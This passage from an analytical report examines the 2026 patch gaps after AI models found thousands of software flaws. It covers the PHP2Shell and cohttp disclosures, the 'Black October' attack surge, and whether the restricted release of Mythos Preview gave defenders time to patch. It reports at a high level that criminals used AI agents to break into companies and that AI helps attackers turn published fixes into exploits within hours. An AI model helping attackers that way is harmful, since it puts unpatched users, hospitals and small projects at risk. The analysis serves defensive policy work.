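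Downstream companies control most of the upstream patch gap because they choose when to adopt a new version. The upstream project can help by making clear which changes matter for security. The product's vendor controls part of the patch gap by deciding how fast to offer the update and whether to install it automatically, and the user or administrator controls the rest. A phone's owner can do nothing about a manufacturer that is slow to adopt a chip maker's fix.

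Projects that work in the open have a third delay, between landing a fix and releasing it. For the Firefox flaws that Anthropic tested, the median delay was 19 days.

### How long the gaps last

Under its Reporting Transparency trial, Project Zero announces each report within about a week. It started the trial mainly to shrink the upstream patch gap. Willis wanted downstream companies to know early that a fix was coming, so they could ask the upstream vendor about it. He expected the announcements to be a nuisance for vendors with no downstream customers, but these vendors now account for a minority of the team's reports.

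Project Zero publishes a running table of its bug reports. On 3 November 2026, it showed that vendors had fixed the flaws in 57 of that year's reports, with a median fix time of 42 days. One column gives the earliest date a user's device is known to have had the fix. The entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57. The other 11 dates all match the date of the fix, and all are for software that its maker delivers directly to users, such as Windows and Chrome.

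After more than a year, the trial has hardly measured the gap it was meant to shrink, because so many dates are unknown. Unknown dates don't necessarily mean long delays, since Apple and Samsung also have many for code in their own products. The table also lists six reports that had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them about Android or Pixel phones, which are Google's own products.

Verizon's annual breach report measures how long customers take to install patches. HCLSoftware, which sells patching tools, cites the 2026 edition as finding that an open vulnerability takes 43 days to patch on average. Others describe the 43 days as a median, up from 32 days a year earlier. The 2025 figure covered flaws in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, so the apparent rise may come partly from counting different flaws.

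*M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of the security firm Mandiant, gives the best-known figure for attackers' speed, an average time to exploitation of minus seven days. Vendors who repeat the number disagree about its starting point. SecPod's *Zero-Day Vulnerability Protection* (2026) counts from the release of a patch, and Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* counts from public disclosure. The two dates are often the same, but they differ when somebody publishes a flaw before the fix is ready.

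The average can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws only after the patch. If they exploit four flaws five days after the fix and a fifth 55 days before it, the average is minus seven days, although four of the five owners could have patched in time. The figure also covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, which are a small share of the total. Adding the seven days to Verizon's 43 would therefore not give the typical period of danger. Both reports mostly describe 2025, so they can't show what Mythos Preview and its rivals have changed.

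### What a public fix gives away

Attackers can work out what a fix changed even without the source code, by comparing the old and new versions of the files that users install. They routinely do this within hours of a release, according to a post by the internet infrastructure company Fastly.

AI mainly changes who can turn a fix into an exploit and how many fixes they can examine. CJ Moses, security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in an October post that most of the exploitation his team used to see came after someone published a working demonstration, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*, a Turkish account of the post. People with less skill can now build an exploit themselves. Silvanovich therefore treats the time from patch to exploitation as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

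The best attackers were already almost that fast at exploiting the most prominent flaws. Amazon saw groups linked to China trying to exploit a flaw called React2Shell within hours of its disclosure on 3 December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AI probably matters more for less prominent flaws, which used to go unexploited for a while because no skilled attacker had time for them.

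### The cohttp fix, August 2026

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain the OCaml programming language and cohttp, a library OCaml programs use for web traffic. In August 2026 a fix for a security flaw in cohttp went up for discussion in a public repository. Review normally takes a few days, and he thought it reasonable to release the fix within a week or two. About ten minutes after the fix became public, his own website began receiving probes for the flaw (quoted in Willison, 2026).

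Madhavapeddy infers that automated programs are watching public repositories. He may be right, but the ten minutes are weak evidence on their own. Public websites receive a steady stream of automated probes for common types of flaw, and he doesn't seem to have established who sent these or why, so their timing may be a coincidence.

More worryingly, he also found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw when he told them only roughly what it was about, so he could have exploited it well before the public patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes his conclusion that "just the *rumour* of a security issue" gives attackers enough to go on. If so, an embargo can fail even when nobody leaks a technical detail, perhaps just because a maintainer mentions that a release is urgent.

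However, cohttp is a small library, so a vague description narrows the search much more than it would in an operating system. Madhavapeddy also knows the code well and knew there was something to find. The PHP leak in October was a partial test of his claim on a larger program. The flaws' CVE numbers circulated for 13 hours before Fastly saw any scanning tool named after them, and by then a video of the exploit was circulating too.

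According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy proposes developing fixes in private, releasing continuously and blocking attacks at the network level while users wait for the patch. He also asked for access to Anthropic's restricted model through Project Glasswing, and meanwhile was using his own Claude account and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

PHP2Shell is a nickname for the two PHP flaws that Calif and Wiz found. According to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*, Wiz reported its findings to the maintainers on 24 August, 13 days after Calif, and OpenAI independently traced the same cause. The maintainers had noticed the underlying problem in 2024 but had not considered it urgent.

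The table combines the PHP Foundation's account with observations from Amazon, Fastly and the network company Cloudflare. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* and Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relay the Foundation's account, and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports the Amazon and Cloudflare figures.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Relative to the fix |
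|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy server | 4 days before |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread online without technical details | 23 hours before |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project announces the fix and brings it forward by a day | 18.5 hours before |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit at work | 18 hours before |
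| 21 October, about 02:00 | More exploit attempts begin to reach Amazon's decoys | 12 hours before |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws | 10 hours before |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes images containing the fix | 6 hours before |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fix | |
| 21 October, by 14:45 | Cloudflare counts tens of thousands of attempts | Within 45 minutes |
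| 21 October, by 16:00 | Cloudflare counts hundreds of thousands of attempts | Within 2 hours |

Amazon's statement supports the claim about the four days, but it is narrower than some of the headlines. The company recorded one attempt, against a decoy server it runs to attract attackers. Moses thinks an attacker was behind it because it came through a commercial anonymisation network. The attempt doesn't show that anyone broke into a real website. Amazon discovered it only on 21 October, when its analysts searched old records, so the company could not have warned the maintainers in time.

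Nobody has explained how the attacker knew about the flaws. The known leaks all came at least three days after the 17 October attempt. Someone inside the embargo may have leaked the flaws privately, or the attacker may have found them independently, as Wiz did. Researchers had also raised the possibility of such an attack as early as 2004. Xataka notes that AI played a large part in the defenders' research, but that there is no evidence it explains the attempt.

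The foundation says the CVE numbers leaked on 20 October with a wrong release time and severity score but no technical details. Some press accounts overstate the leaks. The numbers reached the public partly through a self-employed consultant, who posted them on the forum Hacker News to alert other PHP users. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that he later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo.

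The PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard more harshly. Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the fix early to prepare, and the foundation said that publishing it let attackers study the change while most users still couldn't install it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted other researchers, told the group immediately and released the fix to everyone, not just customers. Scanning had begun hours before Chainguard published, so the release can't have started it, though it may have made things worse.

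ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that about three weeks later, there had been millions of attempts to exploit the flaws but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. About a third of the traffic that Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaws was labelled as defensive by its senders. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar, in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), that most public exploits didn't work reliably on real systems, though he expected them to improve.

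Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that a researcher at Perplexity recorded attackers successfully running code on decoy servers, which were set up in ways that made the attacks easier. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln warned that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. On this evidence, Silvanovich's figure of zero is about right for attempts on a famous flaw, but it was too pessimistic for successful attacks on typical servers, at least in the first three weeks.

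### "Black October"

Security workers and forum users nicknamed October 2026 "Black October", a label that covers both newly disclosed flaws and actual attacks. Sundararajan's *Black October* lists PHP2Shell, a GitLab flaw of the highest possible severity, weak keys behind some website certificates, and the hacking of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* adds reports that one criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and that another had automated attacks on hundreds of organisations with a tool called ARTEX. It also includes the largest software update Microsoft had ever issued, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws.

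Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out that a newly disclosed flaw doesn't mean an attack has taken place. The Microsoft update was a success for defenders, since many of the flaws had apparently been found with Claude's help.

LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) reports that most of the 16 technology, insurance and security companies in a Reuters survey saw 30% to 100% more attacks in October than a year earlier or in other months of 2026. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year because its teams were at their limit. On the same day, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

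The survey doesn't show a uniform rise, however. Rapid7 recorded 41% more attacks but no more critical incidents. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in cases over the previous year, though Sophos's billable hours rose by 23%. These companies sell protection or investigations, and they compared October with different periods. Attackers also had limited capacity. Sygnia's chief executive said that when one American victim tried to pay a ransom, the hackers replied that they were too busy and would get back to it.

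### Keeping the fix private or landing it in public

A project can develop a fix in private and release it to everyone at once, as PHP tried to do. The PHP Foundation advises maintainers of PHP projects to keep a security fix off every public branch until a fixed version is available, because a commit with a revealing title "is the disclosure". This prevents attackers from seeing the fix before its release, as they can with Firefox's fixes. But fewer people can review and test a private fix, and everyone who knows about it must keep it secret. The consultant's post shows how easily a warning can be passed on without the conditions attached to it.

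A project can also land the fix in public without saying that it concerns security. This is quick and lets maintainers work as usual. It used to be reasonably safe because an attacker had to pick the fix out from hundreds of other changes, as in curl's June release. Judging by the cost of AISLE's FreeBSD scan, a small model could now read them all for very little money. It would raise many false alarms, but an attacker needs only one real flaw. Distributors, meanwhile, can't hurry to adopt a fix if nobody has told them that it matters. Landing a fix quietly therefore tends to lengthen the upstream patch gap while hiding the flaw from attackers less and less effectively.

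Frequent routine releases shorten the wait between landing a fix and releasing it. If a project publishes every c days and fixes land evenly between releases, a fix waits c/2 days on average. Curl's last two releases before July were 56 days apart, which gives an average wait of 28 days. PHP's four-week cycle gives 14 days, and a weekly cycle would give 3.5. Maintainers can shorten the wait further for a sensitive fix by landing it just before a release.

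Each release takes time to test and package, and downstream companies have to keep up. If a device maker adopts a new version of a library only twice a year, weekly releases of the library change little for its customers. Frequent releases do help maintainers avoid drawing attention to a serious fix, since an unscheduled release suggests that there is one.

### Warning distributors early

Warning distributors before a release can narrow the upstream patch gap. Curl and PHP both do this, and Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* defends the practice. Participants mark information under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels dating from 1999 that show how widely recipients may share it. The labels aren't legally binding, and Akamai complains that some companies treat early access as a marketing opportunity by racing to be first.

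A project could punish a member that publishes early by dropping it from the list, but this would also delay fixes for that member's users. A shorter notice period seems a better remedy for most flaws, since distributors with automated builds may need only a day or two. Complex changes such as PHP's, which required distributors to prepare several old versions, would still need longer.

Project Zero's announcements warn every downstream company at once without anyone having to manage a list. Willis argued that an announcement is "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it gives no technical details. That was reasonable in July 2025, but if Madhavapeddy is right about rumours, even a product name can now help an attacker, especially when the product is as small as one image library. The announcements are worth that risk only if downstream companies act on them, and with so many dates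 unknown it is hard to tell how often they do.

### Protecting users before the patch

A mitigation is a temporary measure that makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. For example, administrators can turn off the affected feature, or a network provider can block suspicious requests before they reach a website. The PHP project published settings that reduced the risk but warned that only updating would fully remove the risk. Silvanovich also encourages vendors to prepare such measures because attackers may find a flaw before defenders do.

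Fastly argues that network providers should wait until the embargo ends to deploy a blocking rule, because anyone can test which requests the rule blocks and deduce the flaw. It calls a rule that another provider deployed before the PHP release "essentially the same as disclosing the vulnerability itself". Fastly competes with such providers, and it leaves out the benefit to the customers whom the rule protected. If an attacker already has the exploit, as one probably did on 17 October, holding back a working rule leaves those customers exposed. The argument for waiting is stronger when nobody has seen an attack. In October, advice that the PHP project had given privately to a few critical infrastructure providers may also have leaked, about 15 hours before the fix.

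Taking a system offline protects it completely and reveals little about the flaw. Britain's NCSC advised organisations that couldn't patch to do this, and the Dutch government, the University of Vienna and London's Metropolitan Police were among those that took sites down. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its guidance on the flaws. Few break-ins have come to light, so many of these shutdowns may have done more harm than the attacks would have, though nobody knew that on 20 October.

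### Automatic updates and orders to patch

Automatic updates can reduce the patch gap to hours or days because nobody has to decide to install them. On 17 July 2026 the WordPress project fixed two flaws that together let an outsider take over a website, its first critical vulnerability of this kind in nearly a decade. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that the release notes mentioned forced automatic updates. Browsers also update automatically, but Google lists a restart as the last step in fixing a Chrome flaw, and people who leave their browser open can delay the restart for a long time.

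Automatic updates can spread a fault to every user before anybody notices it. Vendors can limit the damage by updating a small share of users first, but the rest then stay exposed while attackers study the fix. Hospitals and factories often can't use automatic updates because they have fixed maintenance windows. Attackers also target the update channel. Between April and July 2026, attackers tampered with files on the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a backup program, and used them to deliver malicious software, according to the Daily Dot.

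Governments can also order organisations to patch. US federal civilian agencies have to follow CISA's binding operational directives, including BOD 26-04, which covers federal patching. An earlier directive, from 2021, made agencies fix any flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities by a set date. CISA had added both PHP flaws to the list by 27 October, six days after the fix, but Cloudflare had already seen millions of attempts to exploit them by then. A rule that requires evidence of exploitation will be late for flaws like these, while a rule that covered every serious flaw would start sooner but make agencies spend most of their time on flaws that attackers never use. Neither rule can shorten the upstream patch gap, because an agency can't install a package that its supplier hasn't built.

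Administrators also have to check whether the fix is installed. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that for many teams this was the hardest part of the PHP response. A distributor that backports a fix may leave the version number unchanged, so a protected server can look vulnerable. Some servers don't reveal their version, and external scans produced both false positives and false negatives.

Nearly three-quarters of the PHP installations on the internet were running versions that no longer received regular support when the flaws became public, according to Tom's Hardware. The PHP project published minimal source code fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1, but administrators had to build these themselves or find a distributor who would. It published no fix for versions 5.4 to 7.3, though some people still using those versions got security updates from volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej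 Surý.

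## What a delay of several months is worth to defenders

Many people have to handle a fix before it protects anyone, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders time to do this. Ee and Kraprayoon borrow the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. They compare it to a lockdown, which helps only if a country vaccinates people before it reopens. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker and many elderly people hadn't taken them, so reopening led to a wave of deaths.

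The case for a head start has four premises:

- Defenders get the capability before attackers do.
- Defenders find the flaws that attackers would later find.
- Users install the fixes before attackers catch up.
- Developers don't replace the fixed flaws with new ones.

If any of these conditions is false, the delay mostly postpones the harm. Each is partly true, but the extent varies greatly between systems such as web browsers and factory controllers.

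### How long a head start defenders had

A defender's head start depends on when they got the model. Each head start in the table ends around 28 August 2026, when Z.ai was due to publish the parameters of GLM-5.3, the first open model to match Mythos Preview at building exploits for a browser component.

| Defenders | First access to a Mythos model | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's launch partners and about 40 other organisations | 7 April | 143 days |
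| About 150 organisations that joined Glasswing later | from 2 June | at most 87 days |
| Customers of Claude Security, for scans only | August | at most 27 days |
| Individuals whom Anthropic approves for Defense Access | 6 October | none (39 days late) |

A volunteer maintainer could therefore apply for a Mythos model only after anyone could download GLM-5.3. In the meantime, both maintainers and attackers had other tools, including GPT-5.5. Even the launch partners had only a 67-day lead in spotting flaws in a limited piece of code before GLM-5.2 came out.

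About 200 organisations had a head start over criminals who depend on public models. Their head start over governments with their own experts was shorter or didn't exist.

### The time one serious flaw takes

The next table uses cases and averages given earlier to add up the days for one serious flaw in three kinds of software. The browser column uses Anthropic's two-week average for a fix, Firefox's 19-day median wait for a release, and the 11 days after which Microsoft's managed service forces a restart. The library column uses curl's 41 days from report to release and Red Hat's three days to package an earlier curl release. The last column uses PHP's 71 days from discovery to release. The library and PHP columns both use the 43 days in Verizon's report for installation. The week for the finder's own checks is an assumption.

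| Step | Browser that updates itself | Library in a Linux distribution | Complex fix, such as PHP's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder's checks | 7 days | 7 days | included in the fix |
| Fix and release | 33 days | 41 days | 71 days |
| Packaging by a distributor | none | 3 days | done in advance |
| Installation on a typical machine | 11 days | 43 days | 43 days |
| Total | 51 days | 94 days | 114 days |
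| Machines still exposed after four months | few | 32% | 44% |
| Machines still exposed after seven months | few | 7% | 10% |

A lag of four to seven months is 122 to 213 days, so a typical machine gets the fix in time in all three cases. But about half of machines take longer than the typical one. The last two rows are calculated by assuming that administrators update half of the remaining machines every 43 days. On that assumption, a four-month delay leaves about a third of the library's users exposed, even if somebody finds the flaw on the first day. The real share is probably higher, because some owners never update.

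Defenders also don't find every flaw on the first day. If the typical machine is safe 94 days after they find the library flaw, a four-month delay leaves them 28 days to find it. A seven-month delay leaves them 119 days.

### Thousands of flaws at once

By May, Mythos Preview had found 6,202 candidate flaws in open-source projects that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers confirmed that rating for 62.4% of the ones they checked, so Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the candidates were serious flaws.

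Between May and November, maintainers released about 3.2 fixes a day for the flaws that Anthropic reported. Suppose a fix is useful only if it comes out at least 43 days before the delay ends, so that a typical machine has it in time. A delay of D days then allows

useful fixes = 3.2 × (D − 43)

| Length of delay | Useful fixes | Share of 3,900 serious flaws | Fixes per day needed for all 3,900 |
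|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 253 | 6% | 49 |
| Seven months | 544 | 14% | 23 |
| One year | 1,030 | 26% | 12 |
| Three and a half years | 3,900 | 100% | 3.2 |

So a delay long enough to fix one flaw is far too short to clear the queue. These figures are optimistic, since they assume that maintainers fix only serious flaws, start on the first day and receive every report at once. Anthropic's models have also found many more candidate flaws since May.

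By the same formula, another month of delay adds about 97 fixes. Doubling the rate of fixing during a seven-month delay adds 544, about as many as extending the delay by five and a half months. Funding maintainers and reviewers may therefore improve safety more than a stricter access policy would, though the two don't compete directly.

Fixing the right flaws first could help even more. Attackers had used about 1.3% of the flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. If the same share applied here, attackers would use only about 50 of the 3,900, and maintainers could fix those in 16 days. Nobody knows in advance which 50, and if maintainers picked at random, the 544 fixes would include about seven of them. Good triage would do better, for example by starting with flaws that an outsider can reach over the internet.

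Patching can go faster than the open-source rate. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox vulnerabilities in April, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). That is 14 a day on one product, over four times the rate at which the maintainers of 680 projects later fixed the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported. Mozilla has paid engineers, controls its own code and can update most of its users automatically, so Firefox is close to the best case for how much a head start can help.

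### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

A fix that everyone installs still does little good if attackers would never have found that flaw, or can easily find another. Schneier (2014) described this problem in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, during a debate about whether the US National Security Agency should keep flaws secret for its own use. If flaws are sparse, defenders can find most of them, and each fix deprives attackers of a flaw they might have used. But when flaws are plentiful, defenders and attackers will mostly find different ones, so defenders' fixes barely slow attackers down.

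In a simple model, a program has V flaws, defenders fix F of them, and an attacker is equally likely to find any of the V. The chance that defenders have already fixed the next flaw the attacker finds is F/V. If defenders fix 271 flaws, that chance is 90% if the program had 300 flaws and under 3% if it had 10,000.

Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. If people tend to find the same flaws at about the same time, fixing them helps more than F/V suggests. He concluded that governments should fix almost all the flaws they find.

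Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, was more doubtful. He compared what happens when a defender finds a flaw first with what happens when an attacker does. A defender publishes the flaw together with a fix, and attackers then break into machines whose owners haven't patched, which does damage C_pub. An attacker who finds it first also has a period of secret attacks, which adds damage C_priv. If the defender keeps quiet instead, there is some chance p that an attacker will find the flaw later. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

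p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

or, rearranged,

C_priv / C_pub > (1 − p) / p

If p is 20%, secret attacks would have to do four times as much damage as public ones for publication to be worthwhile. They would have to do equal damage if p is 50%, and only a ninth as much if p is 90%. Rescorla thought secret attacks probably did less damage than public ones because fewer people know about the flaw, in which case publication is worthwhile only if p is above 50%.

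The value of p depends on how dense flaws are, so Rescorla looked for signs that people were using up the supply of flaws. In a public database of vulnerabilities, he could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. The fastest decline the data supported was a half-life of about two and a half years. He suggested putting less effort into finding flaws and more into recovering from them, and he favoured automatic patching because it lowers C_pub. When a mailing list member objected that, in his experience, people often find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that this was "certainly an open question which hasn't received enough study".

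Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with better data on a single system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first. Rescorla's database often failed to record that a flaw was also present in older versions of a program. Ozment and Schechter instead read the source code's history to see when each flaw had entered it. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 had been there from the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model fitted to the intervals between reports, Ozment and Schechter estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been reported, which would mean about 129 at the start and about 42 left.

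That is good evidence that the supply of flaws is limited but declines slowly. Of the old flaws that people reported, the first half took at least 2.6 years to surface. The study also couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so reports might have fallen because researchers lost interest. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) gives some reason to worry about this, because it found that the number of fixes to Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat changed in proportion to the number of people committing them. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, added nine years of Firefox data and found that both had become less vulnerable.

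AI probably strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws, because it raises p, the chance that attackers will find the same flaws. An attacker who gets an open model five months after defenders had one of roughly equal capability will probably find many of the flaws they found. Where owners patch slowly, AI also raises C_pub, the harm from attacks after disclosure, since attackers can turn a fix into an exploit within hours. Rescorla's inequality therefore favours finding and fixing flaws most clearly in software that updates itself, and least clearly in software that is rarely patched, such as a library inside a television.

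One scan can miss many flaws, even with a strong model. The Mythos scan of curl had confirmed only one flaw by May, but in June curl fixed eighteen, most of which the scan had missed. Less than two weeks before those fixes, on 11 June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had taken the single confirmed flaw as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could.

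### Firefox after 271 fixes

Firefox is the best test so far of whether models can exhaust a program's flaws. Before Mythos Preview, Mozilla and Anthropic scanned it with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148. Fourteen were high severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). An early version of Mythos Preview then found the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity.

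The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws. The old ones included a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old one, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla also says it had greatly improved the software around the models, so the model alone doesn't account for the jump from 22 bugs to 271.

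Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that Holley believes automated techniques now cover "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs", as far as Mozilla can tell. If so, Firefox has few enough flaws for defenders to win.

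In early November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The fall from 271 to 81 is consistent with a shrinking supply of flaws, but the later search used a different model and budget, and Mozilla had spent the intervening months finding and fixing flaws with AI itself. The 81 could also include flaws in code written since April. The result does show that Mozilla had not found all the flaws.

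Mozilla's public counts can't settle the question. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) say in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that many recent releases have contained more security fixes, but also that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw its own staff find, instead of grouping them under one CVE number. The number of advisories would therefore rise even if the number of flaws stayed the same.

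A better test would be to run the newer model on the old code and see how many of the same flaws it finds. The overlap can also be used to estimate the total number of flaws, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If one search finds 271 flaws and a hypothetical, independent search of the same version finds 300, of which 200 are the same, the total is about 271 × 300 / 200, or 407. If only 20 are the same, the total is about 4,000. Two language models may not be independent, since they probably find the same easy flaws, so the true total would be higher than the estimate. Nobody seems to have published such a test on Firefox. For the head start, the overlap matters more than the total. If an open model run on Firefox 149 mostly found flaws that version 150 fixed, the 271 fixes would have removed most of the flaws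 an attacker could have used.

### New flaws in new code

Of the 140 OpenBSD flaws that Ozment and Schechter studied, 53 entered the code after the study period began, or about three new flaws for every five old ones. Shi and colleagues concluded that OpenBSD and Firefox had become less vulnerable, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. Dana (2024), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, quotes a measurement study of open-source projects that found no evidence that developers introduced significantly fewer new vulnerabilities over time.

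On this evidence, fixing flaws does not permanently reduce their number in any program that is still growing. A single round of scanning during a head start removes some of the existing flaws, but the total then rises again.

If defenders scan each code change before releasing it, the flaws they catch never reach users, so attackers gain nothing from finding them. Holley now describes AI review as a phase that all software must go through. Defenders always see new code first, and they keep that advantage as long as their models are about as good as the attackers'. The permanent benefit therefore comes from continued access to strong models, and a delay helps mainly by letting defenders fix the flaws in existing code first.

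Jacobs reports that executives at large technology companies have told Holley they expect to reassign thousands of engineers for months to get through that phase. Small projects have no engineers to reassign, and Holley warns that many maintainers lack the access and capacity to do the same.

### Software that no patch will reach

Finding a flaw in abandoned software doesn't help its users, however long the delay, because nobody is left to fix it. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, gave the example of Cisco firewalls that customers were still using seven years after the company stopped selling them in 2009. Other devices can't receive updates, or their owners don't know what software is inside them. Ee and Kraprayoon add that faulty hardware can stay in service for decades, so they want its makers and users to have early warning to prepare workarounds.

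Organisations such as hospitals, utilities and ports often run old systems and underinvest in security. Many of these systems have survived because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Ee and Kraprayoon expect this to change quickly once AI makes attacks cheap.

Defenders can also reduce the harm that flaws cause. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and thorough logs, because these work even if a patch doesn't arrive in time. In December, according to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC told organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, use passkeys, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to a break-in. He advised replacing or disconnecting any internet-facing system that its owner can't scan, patch or monitor, and assuming in the meantime that somebody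 may already have broken into it. He also wants organisations to patch within hours instead of the 43 days they now take.

Developers can also build protection into the software. During the period Ozment and Schechter studied, the OpenBSD team added tools that guard part of a program's memory and randomise how it allocates the rest. These tools make many flaws less severe without removing them, so the study's count of flaws doesn't capture their benefit.

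If flaws are dense, these protections are worth more than patches, because they also work against flaws that nobody has found. They don't require a restricted model, so any organisation could have started on them in April. But they take time and money. A hospital can turn on multi-factor authentication within a few months but may need years to replace its scanners, so a delay of four to seven months is long enough only for the cheaper measures.

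Postponing harm has some value even if defenders waste the time. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates the damage from attacks like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything. It draws on a survey of a small group of security experts and skilled forecasters, who considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to build the exploits that such worms need. It concludes that the extra damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. Under this scenario, the respondents' median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled.

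If the extra damage were $6 billion a year, an illustrative figure, a five-month delay would put off $2.5 billion of it. The saving would last only to the extent that fewer machines were vulnerable when the delay ended. GovAI stresses that its estimates are very uncertain. The respondents also disagreed about which release policy would reduce the risk most.

### What the attacks of 2026 show

People who support restriction, people who think it achieves little and people who think it does harm should expect different patterns of attack.

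Supporters see the delay as a useful transition. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* treats the rise in these capabilities as a national security risk that calls for urgent action, and counts Glasswing as a form of differential access. If supporters are right, exploitation should have stayed near its usual level until open models caught up in late August, then risen, but by less in products whose makers had used Mythos Preview.

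Others think substitutes make restriction nearly pointless. If they are right, attacks should have risen after the release of a public model, either GPT-5.5 in April or GLM-5.2 in June. If criminals never needed new exploits, attacks shouldn't have responded to any of these releases. Epoch AI notes that sceptics made a version of this point when GPT-5.5 arrived without a catastrophe. But the lack of a catastrophe then is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because Epoch AI's cyber index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead.

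If restriction leaves most defenders without the tools they need, as some critics think, attacks should rise while it lasts, mainly against organisations without access. Jaya Baloo of AISLE holds a similar view. Jacobs reports a related concern from Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who argues that Mythos could deepen the inequality between large companies and the volunteers whose code they depend on.

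In the first half of the year, attackers used the flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI at about the same rate as any others, so the data show no surge. That fits both the supporters' view and the view that attackers weren't short of exploits. The data are of little use for judging GLM-5.2, which had been out for only 17 days when the half-year ended. Mandiant's and Verizon's latest annual reports cover too early a period to help.

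Nathan Lambert judged September to be quiet, but most of the companies that Reuters surveyed reported more attacks in October. Supporters of the delay would expect roughly this, a rise two months after GLM-5.3's release, since criminals need some time to adopt a new tool. But October was also the month of the PHP flaws, which would have drawn attackers in any year, and some of the surveyed companies saw no increase. None of these figures show how many attackers used an open model.

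When investigators do know which tools an attacker used, the evidence supports the sceptics, at least for ordinary crime. The hacker Tom Uren described used models that were on general sale before Mythos Preview existed, so limits on Mythos Preview could not have stopped him.

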